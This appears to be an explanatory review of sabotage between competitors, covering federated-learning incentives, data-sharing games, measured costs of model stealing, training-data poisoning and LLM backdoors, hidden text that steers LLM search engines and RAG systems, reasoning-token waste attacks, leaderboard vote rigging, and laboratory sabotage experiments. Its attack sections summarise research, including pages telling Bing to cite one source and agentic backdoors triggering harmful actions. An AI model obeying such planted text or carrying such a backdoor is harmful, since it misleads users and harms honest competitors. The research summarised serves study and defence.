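| Each works alone | 100 | 100 | −200 | −200 |
| Both report honestly | 50 | 50 | −100 | −100 |
| A distorts, B trusts the pooled figure | 50 | 125 | −25 | −325 |
| A distorts, B partly discounts it | 50 | 80 | −70 | −190 |
| Both distort and partly discount | 80 | 80 | −160 | −160 |

B's caution limits the damage but does not remove A's incentive to add noise. B still gives the pooled figure some weight, so A can raise its own reward from −70 towards −50 by adding more. B has the same incentive. As both add more noise, each gives the pooled figure less weight, and both rewards gradually fall back to the −200 they would have had alone.

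Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of firms. The game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of choices where no firm gains by changing only its own) in which every firm's distortion is finite. Some firms always want to distort more, until the pooled figure is useless.

That result depends on letting firms send absurd reports. A bank that reported an average fraud loss of $9m would attract attention. Dorner and colleagues therefore also consider firms that add noise only up to a limit. If every firm goes to the limit and discounts the pooled figure as well as it can, each firm's error is

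*V* × (1 + *k*) ÷ (*N* + *k*)

Here *V* is the error of a firm working alone, *N* is the number of firms and *k* is the variance of the noise as a multiple of *V*. With ten firms and a *k* of 1, each firm's error is about 18 per cent of what it would be alone, compared with 10 per cent if every firm were honest. Firms therefore keep most of the benefit of collaboration despite sabotage on this scale.

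### Making honest reports pay

Dorner and colleagues' main remedy is a fine. The server charges each firm *C* times the squared gap between the firm's report and the average report. The fine requires neither access to anyone's data nor proof that a firm cheated.

In the two-bank example, *C* must be greater than 1. When *C* is 1.2, an honest bank pays an average fine of 60, because honest reports differ by chance. Its reward falls to −160, which is still better than −200. If A adds its noise, its fine rises to 150. Its reward is then −175 even when B trusts the pooled figure, so A does better by being honest.

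Fines are an expensive way to keep two banks honest. Joining is worthwhile only if the banks care enough about accuracy, which means that λ must be greater than *C* + 1. Two banks with a λ of 2 or less would therefore do better to work alone than to pay fines large enough to keep them honest.

With three or more firms, the server can divide each firm's fine among the others, so that honest firms pay nothing on average. This does not work with two firms. Their reports are always equally far from the average of the two, so the firms owe identical fines, and giving each firm the other's fine cancels the penalty. The server can detect that the two reports disagree but cannot determine which one is wrong.

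Larger groups need much smaller fines, because a single false report affects the others less and stands out more from the average. When the server redistributes the fines, *C* must exceed 1/3 for three firms but only 1/80 for ten. The ten firms will also want to join if λ is above about 0.12, so even firms that care much more about hurting competitors than about their own accuracy would take part honestly.

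For consortia that cannot agree on payments, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server send a less accurate result to any firm whose report looks suspicious. This penalty does not affect a firm that ignores the result, so such a firm could distort its reports without limit. Dorner and colleagues originally overlooked this gap and found it when they used a language model to help translate their results into Lean, a proof-checking language. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm relies on the server's result at least a little, so it offers no protection against a member that has joined only to do damage.

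Fines can also be used with models that learn over many rounds. Dorner and colleagues tested this on handwriting data, treating each of about 3,600 writers as a firm. In each of 10,650 rounds, three writers sent updates, and a third of all writers added noise. Without fines, adding noise raised these writers' rewards, but with large enough fines they did best by adding almost none. Nine in ten honest writers paid less than 0.006 in total, while heavy noise raised the model's error by 0.042. In a second test, on the sentiment of tweets, the fines were a heavier burden on honest participants. Under the largest fines that the researchers considered, one in ten honest participants paid more than 0.034, while moderate noise raised the error by 0.079.

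Participants with unusual data pay the most in fines. A small bank with rural customers might owe large fines for honest reports and leave, although its data could be what the shared model lacks. A large enough group of colluding members could also reduce its fines by pulling the average towards its own false reports.

Other schemes reward members for the amount of data they report using or the accuracy they report achieving. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a self-interested member would then claim the best possible result and skip the work of training. Dorner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing members' reports with each other.

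Under a rule from Tan and colleagues, the server never lets one competitor's updates reach another, even indirectly. For example, two hospitals in the same city may compete for patients, while a hospital elsewhere competes with neither. The server would not let the third hospital learn from one and help the other. If the rule works, it should also block sabotage, because a false update can't damage a model it never reaches. But it doesn't help a group in which every member competes with every other, as national banks often do.

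### When sharing is worth it at all

A firm that expects to lose from sharing can refuse, and would then have no opportunity for this kind of sabotage. In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) work out when two firms would agree to pool all their data. Their example is a pair of taxi companies that use trip records to schedule drivers. More data lowers a company's costs, but sharing lowers its competitor's costs too.

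When the companies compete by choosing how much service to offer, and costs fall in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of records *n* grows, company 1 gains from sharing if

(2 − γ) × (1/*n*₁ − 1/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) > γ × (1/*n*₂ − 1/*n*₁)

γ measures how similar the two services are, and at 1 they would be perfect substitutes. The left side reflects the cost that company 1 saves by learning from the extra records, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. If the companies have equal amounts of data, neither has an advantage to give up, and both gain. If the services don't compete at all, sharing is always profitable.

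With a γ of 0.5, a company should share only if its competitor holds at least a third of the combined data. The threshold rises to 40 per cent when the services are closer substitutes, with a γ of 0.9. If the companies compete on price, which is usually fiercer, the two thresholds rise to about 35 and 47 per cent. Harder learning tasks make sharing more attractive because each extra record is worth more.

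The companies can also bargain over how much to share. The smaller one then shares all its data, while the larger one may withhold most of its own. If γ is 0.5 and the larger company has three times as many records as the smaller, Tsoy and Konstantinov's approximation has it sharing only about 7 per cent of them. They assume that the shared data is genuine, but a firm that could send false data undetected might agree to a deal it would otherwise refuse.

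*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) describes a market in which two firms sell predictions and every customer would choose the better model if prices were equal. If the firms share everything, their models become identical. Each firm then undercuts the other until the price is zero and neither earns anything.

Both firms earn more if only the weaker one shares. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the firms start at 0.8 and 0.4. If the weaker firm's help raises the stronger model to 1, the stronger firm's revenue rises by about 42 per cent and the weaker firm's by about 13 per cent. The weaker firm gains because the products are now less alike, so they compete less on price.

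Werner and colleagues also design a scheme in which both firms share. In each round, the stronger firm improves first and then helps the weaker one only as far as it can without losing revenue. If the stronger firm improves too fast, the weaker one may never reach the level that a fair bargain would give it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, both firms earned more than when only the weaker one shared. The scheme relies on both firms exchanging honest information.

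Their revenue formulas also indicate when each firm would gain from sabotage. The stronger firm earns more when the weaker model gets worse, so it has a motive for sabotage. The weaker firm loses revenue when the stronger model gets slightly worse, because the products become more alike and prices fall. Small-scale sabotage of the leader would therefore hurt the weaker firm, contrary to what the contest models usually predict. The weaker firm would still profit from an attack that left the leader far behind it.

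Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*. They consider firms that compete on the quality of their models rather than on price, such as hotel-booking sites, where the hotels set the prices. They prove that these firms can always share data in a way that leaves every firm better off. Under one contract that achieves this, the firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, and each of the others receives just enough to keep the firms' relative market shares the same.

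Suppose one site turns 40 per cent of its visitors into customers and another turns 30 per cent. If all the data would raise the first site to 44 per cent, the contract gives the second enough to reach 33 per cent. Both improve by a tenth, and neither wins visitors from the other. The contract also gives firms no reason to understate how much data they have, but it does not solve the problem of firms that submit false records.

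### Misreporting without rivalry

Firms may also distort their updates without wanting to harm anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies members that have different data and care only about their own accuracy. Each wants a shared model that suits its own customers, and can shift the model in that direction by exaggerating its updates.

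In one of their examples, four members must agree on a single setting. Their ideal values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third member's losses grow three times as fast as the others' as the setting moves away from its ideal. Honest updates lead to a setting of 1.25. If the first member triples its updates, the setting falls to about 0.94. The first member's loss drops from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third member's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

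The first member was only trying to improve its own results, though the third might well suspect sabotage. A consortium that finds a distorted update therefore can't infer the motive from the damage. Chakarov and colleagues propose payments that make nearly honest updates the members' best choice. In tests on images and text, these payments removed the incentive to exaggerate.

### Assumptions and real consortia

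The fines that Dorner and colleagues propose work only if whoever runs the server knows roughly how much firms gain from their competitors' errors. If a firm gained ten times as much as assumed, *C* would have to be ten times as large. The firms must also be able to put a monetary value on accuracy, and someone must be able to make them pay the fines.

The model includes no legal penalty, so it probably overstates how attractive sabotage is. If each point of reward in the two-bank example is worth $1,000, Bank A gains at most $75,000 by adding its noise. The $250,000 expected penalty that the rival vendor faced in the earlier example would be enough to deter it. The other bank could also end the collaboration, which would cost A another $100,000 compared with honest pooling. But a bank that added only a little noise could plausibly blame poor data, so its chance of punishment might be close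 to zero.

In November 2026, Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and the association of German savings banks announced a joint company to detect fraud. According to *Rivalerna går samman* (Colliander, 2026), the banks will be able to warn one another without handing over all their customer data. Sharing warnings, like training a shared model, requires a bank to trust what its competitors send.

Governments are also pushing competitors to share data. The European Union's Payment Services Regulation obliges payment companies to share fraud data with one another, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud* that two United States bank regulators have encouraged banks to use expanded legal protection for sharing such information voluntarily. A reluctant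 bank that cannot legally refuse to share may be more tempted to send poor data.

There seems to be no public report of a consortium member sabotaging a shared model to hurt a competitor. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such sabotage doesn't happen, because a consortium might mistake mild sabotage for poor data, and one that caught a member would have little reason to publicise it.

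## Experiments on what attacks cost and achieve

The earlier example of two competing vendors assumed that an attack costs $20,000 and raises the victim's chance of losing a contract by 20 percentage points. Computer scientists have tested many attacks, on commercial services and on models they trained themselves, and their results can replace some of this guesswork. The attacks often cost far less than $20,000. Their chances of success vary much more, and usually fall when several attackers with different goals target the same system.

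### Copying a model through its answers

By 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a prediction model on it and query the model online. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how many queries it took to rebuild such a model. They copied only models they had trained in their own accounts.

| Service | What the model learned from | Queries | Time |
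|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Credit applications | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input that Tramèr and colleagues tried. Copying was easy because the services returned a precise confidence score with each answer. In the simplest models, called logistic regressions, the score depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, so each query gives the copier one equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 queries are usually enough to find them. When the researchers used answers without scores, copying some models took up to 100 times as many queries.

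BigML's minimum charge for a thousand queries was between $0.10 and $5, depending on the customer's subscription. At those rates, copying the steak model would have cost between $0.40 and $20.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that copying a model saves money when it costs less than the query fees it avoids. A customer that needed 4,000 predictions from the steak model would save nothing, but one that needed a million would avoid up to $5,000 in fees. Copying hurts a provider that trains models cheaply and expects to recover the cost from later queries. A rival provider could gain more than the avoided fees by selling predictions from the copy.

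These models were tiny by current standards. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a company that wants to copy its abilities has to use distillation, which takes far more queries.

### The price of corrupting training data

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) worked out what that would cost. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures later. Some of the addresses lapse and go on sale, and whoever buys them decides what later users download from them.

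An attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed web addresses and gained control of about 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01 per cent. In ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images. Older collections were cheaper to corrupt because more of their addresses had lapsed.

Some earlier attacks worked by altering only 0.01 per cent of the data, but they assumed that the attacker could change both the captions and the images. Someone who buys an expired web address can change only the images.

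Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a collection of this size. They warned the maintainers of the ten collections, and six now come with a way to check whether an image has changed since it was listed. Attacking those six would probably cost much more today.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training text to poison it. Under that assumption, large models would be the hardest to poison, because they learn from the most text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or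 500 corrupted documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not reliably in any of them with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

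A backdoor that produces gibberish would help a provider's rival only if customers often used the trigger phrase or the rival could put it where the model would read it. In its account of the study, Anthropic suggests that someone could plant the phrase on a website so that models fail when they retrieve text from it. It also cautions that the same pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to corrupted text depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

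Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main problem is getting any web page into the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment on a website would enter a model's training data. They simulated the comments to avoid posting on real sites. Of about 182,000 web pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The software that converts pages to plain text kept the comment 72 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters that remove poor material. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13 per cent chance that a comment would reach the training data through a randomly chosen page.

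At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 corrupted pages would have to try about 190,000. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with one would succeed about 4 per cent of the time and need roughly 6,300 attempts. Online advertisements, which a competitor could buy legally, were useless because their content never reached the extracted text.

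Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text could turn a model against a competitor. They trained models on passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model rated a sentence praising the favoured company as more likely than the same sentence about its competitor. The passages made up 0.1 per cent of the training text in these results:

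| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Clean, after instruction training | Poisoned, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Instruction training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduced the favoured company's advantage in the larger model from 19 points to less than 3. Commercial chatbots also go through instruction training, so a company that paid for this kind of promotion might get very little for its money.

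Backdoors seem to survive later training better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that carry out tasks on a user's computer. They planted a rule in the early training text that made the models take a harmful action when a certain cue appeared, then trained them further on clean data. With the more effective type of cue, the smallest model still took the action on 13 per cent of test prompts, and the largest on 93 per cent. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries per prompt and counted the attack as successful if the model took the action even once, so the rate for any one try was lower.

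One possible reason for the difference is that instruction training changes how a model answers questions in general, which weakens a broad preference for Boeing. The training never includes the secret cue, so it does not correct the model's response to that cue. Hu and colleagues' attack was also much larger than the one with 250 documents. Their corrupted material made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 100 million tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text), compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents.

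*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that some poisoned examples had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone, but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example shows the odd behaviour, the model may learn it as part of the task. The contrast with clean examples teaches the model to produce the behaviour only when the trigger is present. A provider that tested a suspicious batch by itself could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

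### Promoting one product over another

Search engines built on language models find relevant web pages, read them and write a recommendation, so a seller can try to influence the recommendation through its own page without corrupting the model's training.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They set up 50 web pages for fictional cameras, books and news outlets. Some of the pages included text that was meant to influence the model and that human visitors would not have noticed.

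Bing became 2.5 times as likely to recommend the manipulated camera as a comparable one. Without the manipulation, it had recommended both cameras every time, so the attacker gained only by making Bing recommend the other camera less often, which is sabotage by the definition used here. In a test against real cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, manipulation raised the fictional cameras' recommendation rate from 34 to 59 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the real cameras.

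The researchers found the same weakness in plugins, which are add-ons that a chatbot can use to get news or flight times. The chatbot chose a plugin with a manipulated description up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable competitor.

The text did not have to be on the seller's own page. In one test, a separate page carried instructions for Bing to cite one fictional newspaper and ignore the others. This worked at most 25 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for direct manipulation. But in 80 per cent of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instructions. A seller who used this method could plausibly deny responsibility, which would lower its expected penalty.

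### What happens when every seller does it

Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when several sellers manipulate the same search. They asked for a recommendation among four competing products and varied how many of the pages contained manipulative text. An honest seller could get more recommendations by joining in, no matter how many others were already doing it. But when all four did it, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything after reading several manipulated pages.

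Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, asks whether two sellers could avoid it if they compete repeatedly in the same market. Each might refrain from attacking for fear of retaliation. Hu finds that this deterrent works best when attacks are expensive and sellers care about future profits. But a defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed can backfire.

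In an example with invented numbers, two sellers share a market worth $100 a month, and a manipulation costs $5. If only one seller's manipulation succeeds, that seller takes the whole market for that month. If both succeed, shoppers stop trusting the recommendations and buy nothing. Once either seller attacks, both attack every month from then on.

| Chance that a manipulation works | Gain in the first month | Loss in each later month |
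|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40.00 | $45.50 |
| 50% | $20.00 | $17.50 |
| 10% | $0.00 | $5.50 |

Suppose that the sellers care half as much about each month as about the one before. Losses in all the later months together then count as much as one month's loss. At a 90 per cent success rate, a seller would give up $45.50 to gain $40, so it does not attack. If the search company improves its defences and the rate falls to 50 per cent, the seller would give up only $17.50 to gain $20, so it attacks. A defence that reduced the rate to 10 per cent would stop the attacks again.

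This requires very impatient sellers. If they cared 60 per cent as much about each month as about the one before, they would refrain from attacking in all three cases. Hu also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. Real sellers see only rankings and sales, which makes retaliation less reliable and restraint harder to sustain.

Attackers can also get in each other's way when they add false documents to a collection that a chatbot consults. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares seven published methods for doing this. Each method first had the system to itself. Then the researchers set randomly chosen groups of methods against each other on the same question, with each one promoting a different wrong answer. These are the results for five of the seven:

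| Method | Success alone | Success against other attackers |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, knowing how the search component works | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | under 1% |

An attack's success when used alone was a poor predictor of its success against competing attacks. AdvDecoding consistently beat the second version of PoisonedRAG when the two were used against each other, although it had been much less successful when each was used alone. A company that tested its attack without competing attacks present could therefore badly overestimate how well the attack would work.

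The researchers expect valuable questions, such as which of two games consoles is better, to attract the most attackers. If so, most attack methods would work worst on those questions. But GASLITE kept most of its effectiveness, so one well-equipped attacker might still win.

### Tests on newer systems

Sellers can also rewrite their pages openly, for example by adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewriting on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Most styles had little effect, and a page's position in the list given to the model mattered far more. Any gains shrank as more sellers adopted the same style, because one seller could rise only if another fell.

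*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of promoting items in a model's ranking, using the same 729 items, most of them products. The most effective method tried many additions to an item's description and kept those that the ranking model responded to best. It moved 24 per cent of the items to first place. The search took about 300 hours on graphics chips, or 25 minutes per item. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, it cost a little over $1 per item.

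Access to the ranking model's internals helped attackers little. Attackers who could inspect the model but did not know the exact instructions it would receive moved at most 10 per cent of items to first place. A general rewrite by another language model, which had no access to the ranking model, moved 22 per cent. Rewriting did better here than Puerto and colleagues found, and differences in testing may explain part of the gap. When Nimase and colleagues scored one method's texts with its developers' own test script, the average gain was five times as large as under the common test.

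They also tested whether a platform could detect the manipulation by using a language model as a judge. With the judge set to wrongly flag 6 per cent of honest descriptions, it caught 60 per cent of the most effective method's edits when one model had written them, but only 22 per cent when another had.

A purpose-built defence may do better. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested seven rewriting methods on two leading commercial language models and three open ones. The methods succeeded 50 per cent of the time on average. The rewritten pages contained no false claims or hidden commands, so ordinary fact-checking would not have stopped them. Li and colleagues trained a filter to move such pages down the list and gave the models written advice on which sources to trust. Together these cut the success rate to 6 per cent, while the models still used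 94 per cent of the honest material.

Some evidence also comes from live products. According to Li and colleagues, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* that these search engines filter out the older tricks for climbing search results, but that text written to influence the language model itself still worked.

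A search engine has to find a real seller's page before the language model can read it, but many experiments skip this step. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that tests of rewriting mostly give the page directly to the language model, without checking that the search engine would still find it. In most of their tests, Nestaas and colleagues told the search engine to look on their own website. They ran one test with an ordinary query about their laboratory, after adding a note to the laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, claiming that only this page was reliable. Perplexity then called it the most reliable source, and both search engines often failed to cite the laboratory's main website. But the GitHub page already ranked near the top of the search results, which a new seller's page would not.

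### Wasting a provider's computing power

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and someone has to pay for the computing power this takes. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant puzzles to web text that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek consulted. The models still gave suitable answers but used up to 18 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and up to 46 times as many on another.

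A client may not notice the attack, because the answers look normal. Suppose an answer usually costs one cent to produce and the attack multiplies this by 18. A hundred thousand affected answers would then cost an extra $17,000. The provider bears this cost if the client pays a flat fee, but the client bears it if it pays for each token.

However, the attack is hard to target, because any model that reads the same web page may try to solve the puzzle, including the attacker's own. A provider can also limit how long its model may reason, though this somewhat lowers the quality of answers to difficult questions.

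### Rigging public rankings

A rival could also attack a provider's reputation rather than its service. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking, which may influence what customers buy.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated dishonest voting with about 1.7 million past votes. Any one model appeared in only about 1 per cent of new comparisons, so an attacker who waited for that model would waste most of their effort. But the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also move the target up or down. The researchers could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes when they used those votes too.

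To manipulate a leaderboard based on users' votes, an attacker has to work out which model wrote each answer, because the website hides the models' names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could identify the model more than 95 per cent of the time. They estimated that about a thousand votes would change the ranking, and worked with the website's developers on defences.

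Both teams ran their attacks offline, so the real ranking did not change. Dishonestly promoting one's own model by voting for it has much the same effect in a ranking as sabotaging a competitor's model by voting it down, since one model can move up only by passing another.

### From a successful attack to a profit

The low prices in these experiments leave out the expected penalty for an attack, which would probably be a company's largest expense. Tramèr and colleagues copied their own models, and Nestaas and colleagues promoted fictitious products. These precautions protected other people, but they also meant that the researchers had no reason to hide and faced no punishment. In the earlier example of two vendors, the expected penalty was far larger than the cost of the attack.

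Researchers can also pick a target that suits their method, but a company has to attack its own competitor, which may use a different model or may already have fixed the weakness. Microsoft began to build extra protections after Nestaas and colleagues reported their results, so a company that relied on the published success rate might succeed less often than it expected.

The researchers counted an attack as successful when it changed a model's output, and none of these experiments measured whether the attacker sold more as a result. The fictional cameras gained 25 percentage points in recommendations. Suppose 10,000 shoppers ask for a camera, the search engine reads the seller's page for a tenth of them, and 2 per cent of those who see the extra recommendation buy the camera. The seller would make about five more sales and, at a profit of $50 per camera, earn roughly $250 before any penalty.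 If the search engine read the page for every shopper, the seller would earn ten times as much, but a seller with such a prominent page would have less need to attack.

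## Measured sabotage in laboratories and on online platforms

Researchers carried out the attacks in the previous section to see what was technically possible, rather than to learn whether people will harm a competitor when they would benefit. Economists have studied that question mainly through laboratory experiments with students and analyses of fake online reviews. Other evidence is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do, and in 2015 Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport.

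### Prize spread in the laboratory

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports a contest with 336 students in Germany. In each group of four, one student played the employer and the other three competed for a prize. The employer chose the total pay and how much more the winner would get than the two losers. Each competitor then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both opponents. Effort and sabotage both cost money, and luck could add or remove up to 60 units of output. The groups played 30 rounds, and the students earned €19.40 on average for about two hours.

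The contest model predicts how much sabotage each prize should produce. Because luck ranged over 120 units, one more unit of sabotage raised the chance of winning by 1/120. It therefore raised expected pay by Δ*w*/120, where Δ*w* is the extra pay for winning. Sabotage of *s* units cost *s*²/20 in the experiment's currency, so the next unit cost about *s*/10. A competitor should stop when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = Δ*w*/12. The table compares these predictions with what the students did. Each figure is the increase over a contract that paid all three competitors the same.

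| Prize spread per round | Extra sabotage, predicted | Extra sabotage, observed | Extra effort, predicted | Extra effort, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.24 | 4 | 4.4 | 14 | 7.1 |
| €0.48 | 8 | 5.3 | 28 | 13.4 |
| €0.72 | 12 | 6.4 | 42 | 17.6 |
| €0.96 | 16 | 8.2 | 56 | 20.9 |

Sabotage rose with the prize, as Lazear had predicted, but only about half as steeply as in the model. The smallest prize produced as much extra sabotage as predicted, but larger prizes added little more. Students also chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average when everyone got the same pay and sabotage could only cost them money, a case in which the model predicts none.

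The instructions normally avoided the word "sabotage" and asked students to choose two numbers. When the instructions used the word and described the game as a workplace, average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. The drop was clearest in rounds where sabotage brought no gain, from 5.7 to 2.3. In rounds with a prize, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be chance. An employee who corrupts a competitor's data knows it is sabotage, so the experiments with neutral wording may overstate how willing people are to do it. However, the wording seems to have deterred few of the students who could win a prize.

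Letting the four players send one another messages cut sabotage from 9.5 units to 4.4. Many groups agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. The effect on sabotage disappeared in the last round, when the players had no future cooperation to protect. Raising everyone's pay without widening the pay gap made students work harder but did not reduce sabotage.

The employers seem to have anticipated sabotage. They offered a prize in about 85 per cent of rounds when sabotage was impossible, and in 59 per cent when it was possible.

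### Lying about a competitor's work

Participants in that experiment committed sabotage by typing a number into a computer. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, gave 160 American students real work and let them misreport one another's results. The students worked in groups of eight and spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality, as did a supervisor. The researchers hired a postal worker to do the same, so they could tell which students had given false figures.

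Every student earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups, the most productive student also won $25. In one version, both the pay and the winner depended partly on the students' reports about one another.

| | Envelopes per student, according to the postal worker | According to the other students |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 bonus, supervisor decides | 12.3 | 11.3 |
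| $25 bonus, students' reports count | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the supervisor was in charge, the bonus raised output by about a tenth. When the students' own reports counted towards the bonus, they under-reported one another's output by two envelopes. Actual output fell below the level with no bonus, although nobody had destroyed any work. Only 60 per cent of these students expected the others to count correctly, and those who expected false reports produced less.

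A student who cared only about winning would have reported zero for everyone else, but only nine of about 280 reports were zero. Fewer than half of the counts were right, though most of the wrong ones were less extreme than zero. Many students also marked down quality, where a harsh judgement is easier to defend than a false count. They undercounted mainly the people who had beaten them, typically reporting a lead of four envelopes as three. This fits the theory that contestants attack the leader. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another laboratory contest in which players who led before the final round attracted the most sabotage. Players worked less in the early rounds because they expected this.

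Some of the false reporting had no financial motive. Students competing for the bonus still under-reported one another's output by nearly one envelope in the version where only the supervisor's figures counted towards it. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that this reaction to competition could account for 47 per cent of the false reporting in the version where false reports could help a student win the bonus.

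### Sabotage for rank alone

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) removed the financial motive to outperform others. They had 585 students in France work in groups of three, decoding numbers into letters, and paid each a flat €1 per round whatever their score. Students who saw a ranking solved an average of 28.8 problems per round, compared with 23.2 for those who never learned how they had done relative to the others.

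In another version, students could pay five cents to take one point off a group member's score, and the victim didn't learn who had done it. About 7 per cent did so in a typical round, and 35 per cent at least once in ten rounds. Those who sabotaged spent a fifth of their wage for the round on it. The average score before any deductions was 25.5, so the threat of sabotage cancelled more than half of the improvement from the ranking. When the winner received a picture of a gold medal and the loser a donkey hat, the share who sabotaged at least once rose to 51 per cent.

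AI developers compete for places on public rankings, and their staff may want to be first even when the position brings in no customers. A calculation based only on profit would leave out this motive, which is more likely to matter to an engineer or a manager than to a company's owners, who bear the legal risk.

People seem much more willing to harm others when they can hide their responsibility. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments in which people can destroy a stranger's money without gaining anything. In the original experiment, people did this 8.5 per cent of the time when the victim would know who was responsible. When the money could also disappear by chance, so that the victim couldn't be sure, the rate rose to nearly 40 per cent. Later studies found smaller but still large differences. A false update to a shared fraud model likewise leaves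 the victims unsure who was responsible.

Two other findings in the review apply to companies, which usually decide in groups and worry about their rivals' plans. In studies with more than 10,000 participants, destruction rose from about 4 per cent to 13 per cent when responsibility was spread over a group, but fell again when members had to justify their choice to one another. In a game where a player could pay to wipe out another's earnings and prevent retaliation, nobody did so when only one side had that power, but the rate of destruction was 78 per cent when both had it, mostly because each feared that the other would strike first. In a similar game, most people who had been willing to strike first chose to defend themselves once a defence was available.

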